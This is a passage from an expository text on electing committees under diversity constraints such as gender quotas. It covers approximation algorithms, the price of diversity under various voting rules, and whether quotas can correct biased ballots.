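where the last sum covers the candidates in Pᵢ. General-purpose software starts by allowing fractions of a seat, which gives an upper limit on the score. It then splits the problem into cases, for example with and without a particular candidate, and discards any case whose upper limit is below the score of a committee it has already found. If it runs to the end, the result is certain to be the best. There is no useful guarantee of how long this takes, but for a few hundred candidates and a few dozen quotas it is usually a sensible first choice. The Chamberlin–Courant rule fits the same format with an extra variable for each pair of a voter and a candidate, which records who represents whom.

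If there are only a few combinations of attributes, an even simpler method works. For example, there are 286 ways to divide ten seats among junior women, senior women, junior men and senior men. For each division that meets the quotas, one takes the candidates with the most points from each combination, and then picks the committee with the highest total. This also works with joint quotas and with gaps. But it quickly becomes impractical as the number of combinations grows. The citizens' assembly with 24 seats and 48 combinations has more than a billion billion possible divisions.

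### Submodular scores and disjoint groups

Under rules such as Chamberlin–Courant and PAV, the greedy algorithm adds the candidate who raises the score most at each step, but it is no longer guaranteed to find the best committee. Bredereck and colleagues show that for nested groups, its committee scores at least half as much as the best one that meets the quotas. Without quotas, the guarantee is 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the best score.

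With quotas, the greedy algorithm's score can fall to about half of the best possible score. Suppose 200 voters must elect one man and one woman, and the score is the number of voters who approve at least one member. The first 100 voters approve the only woman and the first man. The other 100 approve the second man, and one of them also approves the first man. The greedy algorithm elects the first man, who has the most approvals, 101. It must then elect the woman, but all her voters already approve the first man, so the score stays at 101. Electing the woman and the second man would have scored 200.

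When a committee needs equal numbers of women and men, Bredereck and colleagues avoid this by choosing a woman and a man together. Their algorithm compares all possible pairs and adds the one that raises the score most. In the example, it finds the best committee straight away.

This method restores the guarantee of 1 − 1/e. For a committee of ten, the algorithm chooses five pairs, and the best balanced committee also consists of five pairs. Adding all five of those pairs to the current committee would raise its score to at least the best score. Since the score is submodular, at least one available pair must close a fifth or more of the gap between the current score and the best score. After five rounds, the gap is at most (4/5)⁵, or 33 percent, of the best score, so the committee reaches at least 67 percent. The guarantee falls towards 63 percent as the number of pairs grows. Even without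 quotas, no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher share for all submodular scores unless every NP-hard problem of this kind has a fast solution.

Celis and colleagues reach the same ratio for any number of disjoint groups and any quotas that some committee can meet. Their algorithm has two stages. The first gives each candidate a fraction of a seat, between 0 and 1, so that the fractions add up to k and each group's total lies within its quota. The expected score of these fractions is the average score if each candidate won a seat at random with a probability equal to her fraction. The algorithm raises the fractions gradually, favouring candidates who would add most to the expected score, and the final expected score is at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible score.

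The second stage turns the fractions into whole seats. Suppose two women have 0.7 and 0.6 of a seat. The algorithm either moves 0.3 from the second to the first, leaving them with 1 and 0.3, or moves 0.4 from the first to the second, leaving them with 0.3 and 1. It chooses the first option with probability 4/7, so that on average each woman keeps the fraction she had. The women's total doesn't change. The algorithm repeats this until each group has at most one candidate with a fraction, and then does the same between groups. A group whose total was 5.3 ends up with five or six seats. Both are within its quota, because the quota's limits are whole numbers and 5.3 was between them.

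The expected score doesn't fall during the rounding, but a single draw can score below the average, and two draws from the same ballots can elect different people. Organisers could repeat the rounding many times and keep the highest-scoring committee, but they should announce the procedure before the election.

When the total number of groups is small, Celis and colleagues can also handle overlapping groups without breaking any quota. They try every way of dividing the seats among the combinations of attributes, find a good committee for each division, and keep the best one. The approximation ratio is again 1 − 1/e. For a committee of ten with two genders and two levels of seniority, there are at most 286 divisions to try.

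### Two results on the Chamberlin–Courant rule

Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule with Borda points, how close a polynomial-time algorithm can get to the best score depends on the quotas. Bredereck and colleagues prove that for committees with equal numbers from two groups, such an algorithm can get as close as one likes. Celis and colleagues prove that with other quotas on two disjoint groups, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best score, unless P = NP.

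The first result relies on the fact that a fairly small number of well-chosen members can represent most voters well. For a committee of 50 women and 50 men, the algorithm first chooses 50 members without looking at their gender. It can't choose more than 50 of either, so the other 50 seats always leave room to balance the committee. A known algorithm for elections without quotas guarantees that the first 50 members reach about 89 percent of the score the committee would have if every voter got her first choice. Under Chamberlin–Courant, adding the other members never lowers this score. For a committee of 200 whose first 100 members are chosen without regard to gender, the guarantee is about 93 percent.

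When the committee is small, the algorithm in the proof tries every possible committee. This takes polynomial time if the required accuracy is fixed, but it isn't practical, because guaranteeing 90 percent accuracy means trying every committee whenever there are fewer than about 120 seats. Integer programming would work better for an ordinary council.

The second result comes from the maximum coverage problem, which is to choose k sets that together contain as many items as possible. Celis and colleagues turn each item into a voter and each set into a candidate in the first group, then add a very large second group of candidates. Each voter ranks the sets that contain her item at the top, the second group in the middle and the remaining sets at the bottom. The quotas require k members from the first group and none from the second. A voter therefore gives the committee almost the maximum number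 of points if one of its sets contains her item, and almost none otherwise. The best committee covers the most items, and even finding it approximately is NP-hard.

The hardness depends on excluding the second group entirely. If voters rank its candidates in the same order, one seat for the group would give every voter a representative near the top of her ranking. A requirement for equal numbers can't exclude a group.

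The method for equal halves also works for looser quotas. If a committee of 100 needs at least 40 women and 40 men, the algorithm can choose any 40 members first and still meet both minimums with the other 60. The resulting committee is guaranteed to get at least about 87 percent of the maximum score. Neither proof covers large committees where a group can have only a few seats.

### Two attributes with a submodular score

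Finding the best committee is harder when the score is submodular and the constraints cover two attributes than when only one of these is true. Most research on this combination is recent and comes from machine learning, where the same mathematics describes how to choose a varied set of data or recommendations. The constraints studied are usually minimums and maximums for one set of disjoint groups, plus a matroid constraint. In an election, the minimums and maximums could be gender quotas, and the matroid constraint could be a limit of two members from any region.

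For two attributes, one can always round a fractional committee so that it meets all the quotas, but the score may fall sharply. In *Fairness in Submodular Maximization over a Matroid Constraint*, El Halabi, Tarnawski and colleagues (2023) constructed cases in which the best fractional solution scores about √m times as much as any admissible committee, where m is the number of candidates, so no rounding method can guarantee a fixed share of the fractional score. They do achieve an approximation ratio of 1 − 1/e if the quotas only have to hold on average over many random draws. A minimum of four women would then allow three women in half of the draws and five in the other half.

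Earlier algorithms that respected the maximums guaranteed about a quarter of the best score but only half of each minimum, rounded down, so a group with a minimum of one could end up with no seats. The algorithm in *Improved Algorithms for Fair Matroid Submodular Maximization* (Mahabadi, Sarkar and Tarnawski, 2026) lets the organisers choose how much of the minimums to give up. It starts with one committee that has a high score but may miss the minimums, and another that meets the quotas but may have a low score. It then moves from the first towards the second by making a random selection of exchanges. For any ε between 0 and 1, each group gets on average at least 1 − ε times its minimum, and the committee's score is on average at least 0.499 × ε times the best score.

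The guaranteed score is low if groups must come close to their minimums. With ε = 0.1, groups get at least 90 percent of their minimums on average, but the guaranteed score is only about 5 percent of the best. The guarantee is so low partly because Mahabadi and colleagues compare the result with the best committee that ignores the minimums, which may score far more than any committee that meets them. In their experiments, the algorithm's scores were competitive with those of a method that ignored the minimums.

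In September 2026, Chekuri, Rohwedder and colleagues improved on this in *Submodular Maximization over Bipartite Perfect Matchings and Matroid Intersection Bases* by comparing the result with the best admissible committee. If the number of groups is fixed, their algorithm gives every group at least 1 − ε of its minimum, respects all the maximums and reaches close to half of the best score when ε is small. Each group gets this share of its minimum in every case, not just on average. Because members come in whole numbers, small minimums are met in full. With ε = 0.1, this applies to any minimum below ten. For example, a group with a minimum of four must get at least 3.6 members, so it gets at least four. However, the committee may have fewer than k members, and the algorithm is only known to be fast if ε is fixed.

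Chekuri and colleagues also studied committees that must meet every quota exactly when the number of groups can grow. In an extreme case, the committee needs exactly one member from each of n departments and each of n regions. Replacing one member would usually break both quotas, so an improvement may require a long cycle of replacements. They show that finding a good cycle is closely related to planning a route of limited length that visits the most valuable places. Their algorithm guarantees a fraction of the best score on the order of 1/log m, which shrinks slowly as the number of candidates m grows. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. They also prove that, under two widely used but unproven assumptions, no quasi-polynomial algorithm can do much better.

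### Whether quotas can be slightly broken

For overlapping groups in general, Celis and colleagues accept small violations of the quotas. Their algorithm again finds a fractional committee and rounds it at random, and it reaches almost 1 − 1/e of the best score, or almost all of it under SNTV. But a candidate may now belong to several groups, so a change that keeps one group's total the same can alter another's. The final numbers lie between

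(1 − 2√(ln p / L)) × ℓᵢ and (1 + 2√(ln p / U)) × uᵢ,

where p is the number of groups, L is the smallest minimum and U is the smallest maximum. For nine groups, the proof gives each draw at least a one in three chance of keeping every group within these limits, so organisers can repeat the draw until it does.

The violations are small only if the quotas are large. Suppose a parliament of 500 has quotas for two genders, three age bands and four regions, and the smallest minimum is 100 seats. The formula guarantees a group with that minimum only 71 seats. If the smallest minimum is eight or fewer, the formula guarantees nothing, so a council that needs at least four women can't rely on it.

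Celis and colleagues suggest setting stricter quotas to make up for the expected violations. To be sure of 100 seats for each of the four regions, the parliament would have to set each region's minimum at 134, for a total of 536 seats, which is more than the parliament has. The approach is better suited to the automated systems they have in mind, such as those that choose films for an airline or recommend news, where a small shortfall does little harm.

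A legal quota normally rules out violations that depend on the algorithm or on a random draw, since these would give losing candidates a good reason to challenge the result, even if the quotas held on average. The law may include some tolerance, as the EU directive does for some board sizes, but that tolerance is fixed in advance and is the same for every board of a given size. If the organisers only want to come close to a target, they can instead reward balance in the score.

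When the quotas are binding, it is better to accept a slightly lower score than a broken quota. If there isn't time to finish an integer programming search, the organisers can stop the software at any point after it has found an admissible committee and keep the best one so far. The software also gives an upper limit on the score of any admissible committee, so they know the most they could gain by continuing. If the committee has 970 points and the limit is 1,000, for example, no admissible committee can beat it by more than 30 points.

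## What constraints cost in voter support, and when the loss is only apparent

Even the best admissible committee may score less than the committee that would have won without constraints. Bredereck and colleagues express the loss as a ratio, which they call the price of diversity:

price of diversity = (best score of any committee of size k) / (best score of an admissible committee).

A price of 1 means that the constraint does not lower the best score. In the election with eight candidates, the marginal quotas lowered the best score from 1,400 to 1,300, a price of about 1.08. In the election with three political camps, requiring at least one woman would lower the best PAV score from 90 to 75, a price of 1.2.

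Celis and colleagues report the inverse of the ratio, which is the percentage of the best score that remains under the constraints. A ratio of 1.08 corresponds to 93 percent, 1.2 to 83 percent, and 2 to 50 percent.

Bredereck and colleagues warn against taking the word "price" literally, because a mixed committee may serve society better in ways the score doesn't measure. The ratio also doesn't show which voters bear the loss.

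### The most that equal halves can cost

Suppose a committee must have as many women as men, and at least k/2 of each are standing. Bredereck and colleagues show that the price is then at most 2. This holds for any submodular score that gives an empty committee zero points and never falls when someone joins. The argument takes four steps:

1. Take the best committee without constraints and split it into any two halves, A and B, with k/2 members each.
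2. Because the score f is submodular, the members of B add at least as much to an empty committee as they add to A. Therefore f(A) + f(B) is at least the score of the whole committee, and one of the two halves has at least half of that score.
3. Each half has only k/2 members, so it can't contain more than k/2 women or more than k/2 men. One can complete it to a balanced committee by adding the women and men it lacks.
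4. Adding people never lowers the score, so this balanced committee keeps at least half of the best score.

The theorem is correct, but its proof has to cover both halves of the best committee. The published proof uses only the k/2 best members of whichever gender has more seats, and they can have far less than half the points. Suppose the best committee of four has three men with 1 point each and a woman with 10. Two of the men together have 2 of the 13 points. The woman and the third man have 11, and adding another woman and another man to them makes a balanced committee.

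The ratio of the best unconstrained score to the best balanced score reaches 2 when all the popular candidates are of one gender. If 100 voters all approve the same ten men and nobody approves a woman, the ten men score 1,000 points under approval voting and a balanced committee scores at most 500. The ratio falls quickly as women's support grows. It is 1.33 if each woman has half as many approvals as each man, and 1.05 if she has 90 percent as many.

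Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, requiring equal numbers of women and men reduces voter support much less on a large committee, because a voter only needs one member she likes. For a committee of 50 women and 50 men, the guarantee of about 89 percent means that the best score without the constraint is at most about 1.13 times the best score with it.

A similar limit applies when the only constraint is a minimum of q women. Celis and colleagues prove, as a step towards another result, that the best i members of a committee of k would score at least i/k of its total on their own. One can therefore keep the best k − q members of the highest-scoring committee and use the other q seats to meet the minimum. The highest score without the constraint is thus at most k/(k − q) times the highest score with it. For a committee of ten, this ratio is at most 1.11 if one woman is required and 1.67 if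 four are. The argument also covers several minimums, even for overlapping groups, if each group has enough candidates and the minimums add up to less than k. If the committee of ten must include four women and three young members, the ratio is at most 10/3.

### Constraints with no limit on the price

Other constraints can destroy almost all of the score. Celis and colleagues give an example with 50 candidates, 200 voters and two seats, in which five groups overlap. The groups have no names in their paper, but they could be languages, professions and residence:

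| Candidate | Language | Profession | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1 | French | accountant | no |
| c2 | German | lawyer | no |
| c3 | French | lawyer | yes |
| c4 | German | accountant | yes |

The other 46 candidates belong to none of these groups. Half of the voters rank c1 first and c2 second, and the other half reverse that order. All 200 voters put c3 and c4 in the last two places, in either order. Under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, c1 and c2 win with 49 points from every voter, or 9,800 in total.

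Suppose the committee must have exactly one French speaker, one German speaker, one lawyer and one accountant. The winners, c1 and c2, meet all four quotas, so the price is 1. If the organisers also require at least one local resident, that committee is no longer admissible. The only committee left is c3 and c4, and each voter's favourite of the two is second to last on her ballot. The score falls to 200, so the price rises to 49. With m candidates, the same construction gives a price of m − 1, which grows without limit as m increases.

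The last quota, a minimum of one local resident, lowers the score only in combination with the other four. On its own, it would allow a committee of c1 and c3, which also scores nearly 9,800 because half of the voters would have their first choice and the other half their second. Organisers can detect this problem before the vote by checking, for each candidate, whether any admissible committee includes her. Here, they would find that only two of the 50 candidates could win a seat.

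At the other extreme, constraints that match the voters' preferences reduce support only a little. Celis and colleagues describe elections with m candidates and k seats in which each voter has a favourite group and ranks all of its candidates among her top k. If every group gets at least one seat, every voter has a committee member from her top k. The constraints then don't lower the score under a version of Chamberlin–Courant that counts the voters with such a member. Under the version with Borda points, the best score without constraints is at most (m − 1)/(m − k) times the best score with them, which is 1.10 times for 120 candidates and 12 seats. Bredereck and colleagues conclude more generally that one can expect a limited loss only if the constraints are fairly loose or match the voters' preferences to some degree.

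### Comparing voting rules

*On the price of diversity for multiwinner elections* (Diss, Gassi and Kamwa, 2024) extends the limit for equal halves to any number of disjoint groups, each with a minimum of at least one seat. It proves that, for separable scores, the price is at most k divided by the smallest minimum, which again gives 2 for equal halves.

They present this limit as the exact worst case for any set of minimums, but it can be exact only if the minimums fill the whole committee. Suppose voters support only men, and a committee of ten needs at least one woman and one man. The formula gives 10, but nine popular men can still win, so the price is 10/9. The price would be 10 if nine seats had to go to women.

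The worst case also depends on the voting rule. Diss and colleagues compare SNTV, Bloc, k-Borda and k-antiplurality. Under k-antiplurality, each voter gives one point to every candidate except the one she ranks last. In their worst case, all the winners without the constraint belong to one group. With the constraint, only one of them keeps a seat, and the least popular candidates take the others.

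| Rule | Highest price | With 10 seats and 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| SNTV | k | 10 |
| Bloc | k | 10 |
| k-Borda | k(2m − k − 1) / [(2m − k − 1) + (k − 1)(k − 2)] | 5.5 |
| k-antiplurality | k / (k − 1) | 1.11 |

It would be a mistake to choose k-antiplurality because constraints lower the committee's score only slightly under it, since the score can miss a real loss of voter support. Diss and colleagues point out that replacing a candidate whom everyone ranks first with one whom everyone ranks second to last leaves the score unchanged, because both candidates get a point from every voter.

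The price even depends on whether a rule's points start at 0 or 1. In an example from the same paper, four voters all rank six candidates in the same order, and k-Borda gives them 20, 16, 12, 8, 4 and 0 points. The top three belong to one group, the next two to another, and the last candidate is alone in a third. Requiring one member from each group lowers the best score for a committee of three from 48 to 28, a price of 1.71. If each voter gave 1 to 6 points instead of 0 to 5, every such committee would gain 12 points. The same committees would win, but the price would be 60/40, or 1.5. Prices are therefore most useful for comparing constraints under the same rule.

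Diss and colleagues also calculate the harm to each candidate who loses a seat. They add up the points of all the original winners who scored at least as high as she did, herself included, and divide by the points of those of them who keep their seats. In the example, the harm is 36/20 = 1.8 for the candidate with 16 points and 48/20 = 2.4 for the one with 12. The highest harm is the "individual price of diversity". It is never lower than the ordinary price, because it leaves out the replacements' points.

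A constraint can also apply to the ballots. Béal, Deschamps and colleagues (2024), in *Multiwinner elections with diversity constraints on individual preferences*, study the loss from requiring voters to alternate between women and men in their rankings, to place a minimum number of each gender in their top k places, or to include equal numbers of each in the first half of the ranking. Under the first rule, a voter who prefers three men to three women would have to alternate between them, keeping her order within each gender.

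Unlike a constraint on the committee itself, requiring ballots to alternate between men and women doesn't guarantee a balanced result, though it can change who wins. Under SNTV, alternation changes nothing, because only first choices count and every voter keeps hers. Under Bloc with two seats, each voter must support one man and one woman. But if 100 voters split their support evenly between two men and among four women, each man gets 50 votes and each woman gets 25, so the two men win.

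### The price in simulated elections

Worst cases are a poor guide to ordinary elections, so Celis and colleagues simulated 1,000 elections, each with 400 voters, 120 candidates and 12 seats. They placed voters and candidates at random on a square map of political opinion, and each voter ranked the candidates from nearest to farthest. The four quarters of the map were the groups. Each quarter had 100 voters, but one had 40 candidates, two had 30 each, and the last had 20.

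Allocating seats in proportion to voters gave each quarter three seats, while allocating them in proportion to candidates gave the quarters four, three, two and three. The table shows the average percentage of the best unconstrained score that remained under the constraints, with a randomly chosen committee for comparison.

| Rule | In proportion to voters | In proportion to candidates | Random committee |
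|---|---|---|---|
| SNTV | 97.0 | 94.2 | 37.1 |
| Bloc | 91.6 | 88.4 | 61.9 |
| k-Borda | 98.9 | 99.3 | 72.6 |
| Chamberlin–Courant, Borda points | about 100 | about 100 | 95.8 |
| Chamberlin–Courant, top 12 | 100 | 100 | 73.5 |

With seats in proportion to voters, the price was thus about 1.03 for SNTV, 1.09 for Bloc and 1.01 for k-Borda. The result for Chamberlin–Courant with Borda points is less impressive than it looks, because even a random committee gets 95.8 percent. A fairer test is how much of the best committee's lead over a random one remains under the constraints. SNTV keeps 95 percent of that lead and k-Borda 96 percent, but Bloc only 78 percent.

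Bloc does worst because of vote splitting. The candidates in the quarter with the most candidates competed for the same voters, so few of them won. A quota for that quarter brings in candidates with fewer votes each, which lowers the Bloc score even though the quarter has as many voters as any other.

The town with two communities shows how misleading this can be. Under Bloc, the smaller community won all three seats, for a score of 120. A quota of two seats for the larger community and one for the smaller lowers the score to 36 + 36 + 40 = 112, a price of 1.07. But the number of voters who like at least one member rises from 40 to 100.

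The simulations show that balance can reduce voter support only slightly when it follows the voters' own divisions. In this model, the groups are regions of opinion and voters prefer candidates who are close to them, so giving each region a seat is roughly what they want anyway. Gender and ethnicity need not line up with opinion. Each quarter also had many candidates for every seat, so there was usually a good substitute nearby. Artificial voters can't show how popular women or minority candidates are in a real electorate, how many of them stand, or whether people would vote differently if they knew about the quota. An average over 1,000 elections can also hide a few in which the constraint greatly reduced support.

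### When ballots undervalue a group

So far, we have judged the committee by the ballots. If voters systematically rate a group's candidates below their real quality, the highest-scoring committee may not be the best one.

Suppose two men and two women stand for two seats. Their true values are 10 and 6 for the men and 9 and 5 for the women, but voters see only 60 percent of a woman's value.

| Candidate | True value | Value on the ballots |
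|---|---|---|
| First man | 10 | 10 |
| Second man | 6 | 6 |
| First woman | 9 | 5.4 |
| Second woman | 5 | 3 |

Without a constraint, the two men win with 16 points. Requiring at least one woman replaces the second man with the first woman and lowers the ballot score to 15.4, an apparent loss by a factor of 1.04. But the committee's true value rises from 16 to 19, the highest possible. If the women really were worth 5.4 and 3, the ballots would be the same and the loss would be real. The organisers can't tell from the ballots alone which situation they are in.

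The minimum works here because the bias affects both women equally, so voters still rank the two women in the right order, and the two men as well. They go wrong only when they compare women with men, and the quota overrides that comparison. But the quota has to be the right one, because if both seats had to go to women, the true value would fall to 14.

Boehmer, Celis and colleagues (2023), in *Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias*, study when this works in elections with ranked ballots. They adapt an earlier model of biased hiring by Kleinberg and Raghavan. Each candidate c has a true quality ω_c. Voters differ in how they see her, so voter v's unbiased value for her is

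w = η × ω_c,

where η is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each voter and candidate. If c belongs to the disadvantaged group, the voter ranks her as if her value were θ × w, where θ is also between 0 and 1. A θ of 1 means no bias, and a θ of 0.5 means that voters see half of her value. The goal is a committee that would score well on the unbiased rankings, although the organisers only have the biased ones.

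In this model, the right minimum is the number of disadvantaged candidates on the committee that would win without bias. Organisers don't know that number, but if talent doesn't depend on the group, the group's share of that committee should be close to its share of the candidates. This is one reason to base a quota on that share. In one of the paper's examples, the k best candidates are twice as good as everyone else, and voters see less than half of the disadvantaged group's value. If k is ten and five of the ten best candidates belong to that group, an SNTV committee chosen without a minimum loses at least a quarter of the true score, provided that there are enough voters and candidates.

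### How many ballots the correction needs

A quota can reserve a seat for a woman, but the ballots still have to show which woman should get it. Under some voting rules, they contain very little information about that.

Suppose 20 men and 20 women of equal quality stand, and voters perceive each woman's value as half of what it is. A woman can then never appear to be worth more than 0.5, so she can come first on a ballot only if all 20 men fall below 0.5. That happens about once in a million ballots, and even then a woman comes first only half of the time. SNTV counts only first choices, so with 10,000 voters, women would almost certainly get no votes. Even if some women were better than others, their totals would nearly always be zero, so a quota would fill its seats more or less at random.

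Borda points use the whole ranking. In this model, a woman who is twice as good as another ranks above her on three ballots out of four, whatever the value of θ, because the bias cuts both women's values by the same proportion. A few hundred ballots are usually enough to show which of the two is better.

Boehmer and colleagues capture this difference in a property they call smoothness, which has three parameters:

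- α describes how much the weakest member of the ideal committee still adds to the score of an average ballot when everyone else is already included, as a share of the most that any candidate could contribute. If α is tiny, most ballots say almost nothing about her.
- γ describes how similar two candidates from the same group can look once the bias is applied, even though one is clearly better. The closer γ is to 1, the more ballots it takes to tell them apart.
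- β describes how close in quality two candidates from the same group can be before the bias may reverse their order. If β is below 1, some mistakes can remain however many people vote.

Their main theorem says that with the right minimum, a greedy algorithm reaches at least β − ε of the best true score with probability 1 − δ if the number of voters n satisfies

n ≥ 16k × log(m/δ) / (α × min(ε, 1 − γ))².

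Under the formula, halving α quadruples the number of voters required. The formula is more useful for comparing rules than for estimating how many voters a real organisation needs, because its estimates are too conservative. With ten seats, 50 candidates, α = 0.5, a margin of 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, it gives about 440,000 voters.

Under Borda, the number of voters that guarantees a good result grows as θ⁻² times a polynomial in the number of candidates, m. Under SNTV and Chamberlin–Courant, it grows as θ^(−2(m − 1)), again times a polynomial. If voters see half of a group's value (θ = 1/2), the bias contributes a factor of 4 under Borda, however many candidates there are. Under the other two rules, it contributes a factor of about 262,000 with ten candidates and 275 billion with 20.

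Boehmer and colleagues also prove that SNTV and Chamberlin–Courant need exponentially many voters in this model, though with a smaller exponent. In their simulations with other kinds of ballots, a minimum also recovered much more of the true score under Borda than under SNTV. Chamberlin–Courant loses little of its score when a quota applies, but it is poor at finding the best members of an undervalued group. Borda is better at finding them, although its winners may all appeal to the same majority.

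The result depends on the bias affecting everyone in the group equally. Boehmer and colleagues also try a model in which voters swap individual members of the disadvantaged group with advantaged candidates ranked below them. Some members then lose more places than others, so if the group is women, the wrong woman can come first among them. A quota can't correct that order, and part of the loss may remain however many people vote.

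A more basic assumption is that all voters draw their rankings from the same distribution. Some may be biased and others not, but apart from bias and chance they agree on what makes a good candidate. This assumption suits a jury choosing the best applicants. In a political election, however, voters may rank a candidate low because they oppose her policies, and then there is no true ranking for the quota to recover.

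### Whether voters undervalue women and minorities

Boehmer and colleagues support their premise with evidence from hiring and admissions, including a study in which faculty members rated male job applicants as more qualified than female ones. Voters may behave differently. Political scientists test this by showing people profiles of fictional candidates with randomly assigned genders and asking whom they would vote for.

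*What Have We Learned about Gender from Candidate Choice Experiments?* (Schwarz and Coppock, 2022) reanalysed 67 such experiments from around the world and found that being a woman raised a candidate's support by about 2 percentage points on average. The gain was somewhat larger for white candidates than for Black ones, among female respondents than among male ones, and among American Democrats and independents than among Republicans. *Errata On Schwarz and Coppock (2022)* corrects four errors in the article, none of which changes a conclusion.

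This is strong evidence against the view that voters are generally prejudiced against women. In the model, it suggests that θ for women is on average close to 1 or slightly above it. If so, a minimum for women would not correct a bias in the ballots, and any loss of score would be a real loss of support.

An average can hide prejudice in particular places, and people may show less prejudice in a survey than when they vote. *Selecting for Masculinity* argues that Republican voters respond little to whether a candidate is a man or a woman but strongly to gender in a broader sense, which the title suggests is masculinity. An experiment that only changes "he" to "she" would miss this preference. The same article notes that in American elections, women who run win about as often as men. Equal treatment by voters could explain this, but it would also happen if voters penalized women and only unusually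 strong women ran.

The experiments also give both candidates the same space on the screen, which removes some of the obstacles that women face in real campaigns. Schwarz and Coppock, in *Do Voters Discriminate Against Women Running for Office?*, point instead to party structures and recruitment, unequal access to donors and campaign money, and differences in what candidates give up by running. In an election, a woman with less money may be less well known and get fewer votes than an equally good man, even if no voter is prejudiced. Her score would then understate her quality, much as in the model, but because of the campaign.

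Results for gender don't automatically carry over to ethnicity. Some voters may reject minority candidates out of racism while others favor them out of a preference for diversity, and these effects can cancel out in an average. If the electorate is 90 percent majority and 10 percent minority, a penalty of 2 points among majority voters and a bonus of 18 points among minority voters give an average of zero. An experiment has to vary both gender and ethnicity to show how voters treat minority women in particular. Van Oosten, Mügge and van der Pas bring together 37 studies that do this in *Gender and Ethnicity in Candidate Choice Experiments*.

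If voters treat women and men alike, a gender quota has little bias to correct, but it should also lose little voter support, as long as enough women stand. Suppose 60 people stand for ten seats, with scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 60 points, and the quota requires five women and five men. If women and men alternate down the list, the top ten already meet the quota, so no points are lost. If only six women stand, with 55, 45, 35, 25, 15 and 5 points, they do about as well on average as the men. But five of the six must now win, including one with 15 points, so the best total score falls from 555 to 465, a ratio of 1.19. This loss comes entirely from the small number of women on the ballot.

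## Rewarding balance instead of requiring it

If only four women had stood for those ten seats, no committee could have met a quota of five women. The organisers would have had to change the rules or leave the seats empty. Quotas can also contradict each other, or reduce the committee's votes by more than the organisers will accept. One solution is to count balance in a committee's favour instead of requiring it.

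### The committee closest to a target

Lang and Skowron start with a target share for every group and look for the committee whose shares are closest. One way to measure closeness is the total gap,

Σ |rᵢ − πᵢ|,

where rᵢ is group i's share of the committee and πᵢ is its target. Another is the largest single gap.

The university department that could not meet all its rounded targets with four seats can still get close, for example with a committee of Charlie, Donna, George and Laura.

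| Group | Target (%) | Committee (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Men | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Area A | 55 | 50 | 5 |
| Area B | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Area C | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Junior | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Senior | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| Local | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| External | 70 | 50 | 20 |

The total gap is 60 percentage points and the largest gap is 20. No other committee from the department's pool does better on either measure. Lang and Skowron name a different committee, with one woman and three men, as the best by total gap, but its gaps add up to 80.

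Minimising the total gap and minimising the largest gap can favour different panels. Suppose both members of a panel should be local, senior and legally trained. Two of the four candidates are local but junior and without legal training, and the other two are senior lawyers from elsewhere. Choosing the two lawyers minimises the total gap, since they meet two targets fully and miss the third completely. Choosing one candidate of each kind minimises the largest gap, since the pair misses each of the three targets by half.

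With a single attribute and enough candidates in each group, both measures give the same result as the largest-remainder method. The same holds for several attributes if at least k candidates have each combination of attributes, because the organisers can then round each attribute separately. Otherwise, the closest committee can give a group far more seats than its target. Suppose a three-seat committee should be 35 percent women and 65 percent men, with every member under 40. If the only candidates are three women under 40 and three older men, the committees with the smallest total gap have two or three women, although the target for women is about one seat.

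Voters can influence the targets in this model, but they don't vote for candidates. This suits citizens' assemblies, and Lackner and Skowron mention selection by lot as an application. In an election, ballots could at least break ties. In the department example, the committee of Ann, Donna, George and Kevin also has a total gap of 60, but it has one junior member too many instead of one local member too many. A vote could decide between the two committees.

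### Meeting quotas as far as possible

Aziz (2018), in *A Rule for Committee Selection with Soft Diversity Constraints*, gives merit a larger role. The candidates have a ranking, which can come from an exam or from the voters' ballots, and the organisers set a minimum for each group. The rule then works in four stages:

1. While there are free seats and some group is below its minimum, add the highest-ranked candidate from such a group.
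2. Give any remaining seats to the highest-ranked candidates left.
3. Swap a member for an outsider whenever this brings some group closer to its minimum and leaves no other group with a larger shortfall.
4. Swap a member for a higher-ranked outsider unless the member belongs to a group that the outsider doesn't, and that group has no members to spare.

Suppose the organisers of a two-seat election want at least one woman, two young members and one member of an ethnic minority. An older man ranks first, an older woman second, a young man third and a young woman fourth. None of them belongs to the minority, so strict quotas would rule out every committee. Aziz's rule first elects the older woman for the women's quota and the young man for the youth quota. In the third stage, it replaces the older woman with the young woman, which adds a second young member and keeps a woman on the committee.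 The older man ranks above both winners, but replacing either of them with him would leave the committee one young member short.

The rule is fast, with a running time that grows at most with the square of the number of candidates. To achieve this, it considers only one swap at a time, so it can miss a quota that another committee would meet, for example when two seats need at least one woman, one young member, one minority member and one local member.

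| Rank | Candidate | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | women, young |
| 2 | b | minority |
| 3 | c | women, minority |
| 4 | d | young, local |

If the rule begins with the women's quota, it elects a and then b, and nobody on the committee is local. Replacing b with d would lose the only minority member, and replacing a with d would lose the only woman. The rule therefore stops, although c and d together meet all four quotas. If it had begun with the local quota, it would have elected c and d. Aziz allows the organisers to rank the quotas by importance, and that order decides the result here. Searching larger swaps would avoid the problem, but it would bring back the NP-hardness of strict quotas.

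A simpler practice is to give bonus points to candidates from under-represented groups. Aziz objects that bonuses set from above can seem arbitrary. They are also hard to get right, since the same bonus could result in three women being elected one year and none or seven the next.

### At least as many of one group as of another

Sometimes organisers only want two groups to have the same number of seats. *Electing a committee with dominance constraints* (Ianovski, 2019) gives the example of a committee that should balance Democrats and Republicans. Reserving half of the seats for each party would shut out independents. Ianovski instead requires at least as many Democrats as Republicans and at least as many Republicans as Democrats, which keeps the parties equal however many independents are elected.

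Suppose six candidates stand for four seats.

| Party | Candidates' points |
|---|---|
| Democrats | 50, 40 |
| Republicans | 45, 20 |
| Independents | 60, 35 |

If each party must get half of the seats, the two Democrats and two Republicans win with 155 points. Under Ianovski's constraints, the best committee has one Democrat, one Republican and both independents, with 190 points. Without any constraint, the best committee has 195 points.

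These conditions are still strict, but they leave more committees to choose from. They don't guarantee that anyone from either group wins a seat. For example, a committee of only independents has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans because it has none of either. Organisers who want both parties on the committee also need to set a minimum for each, which Ianovski's model allows.

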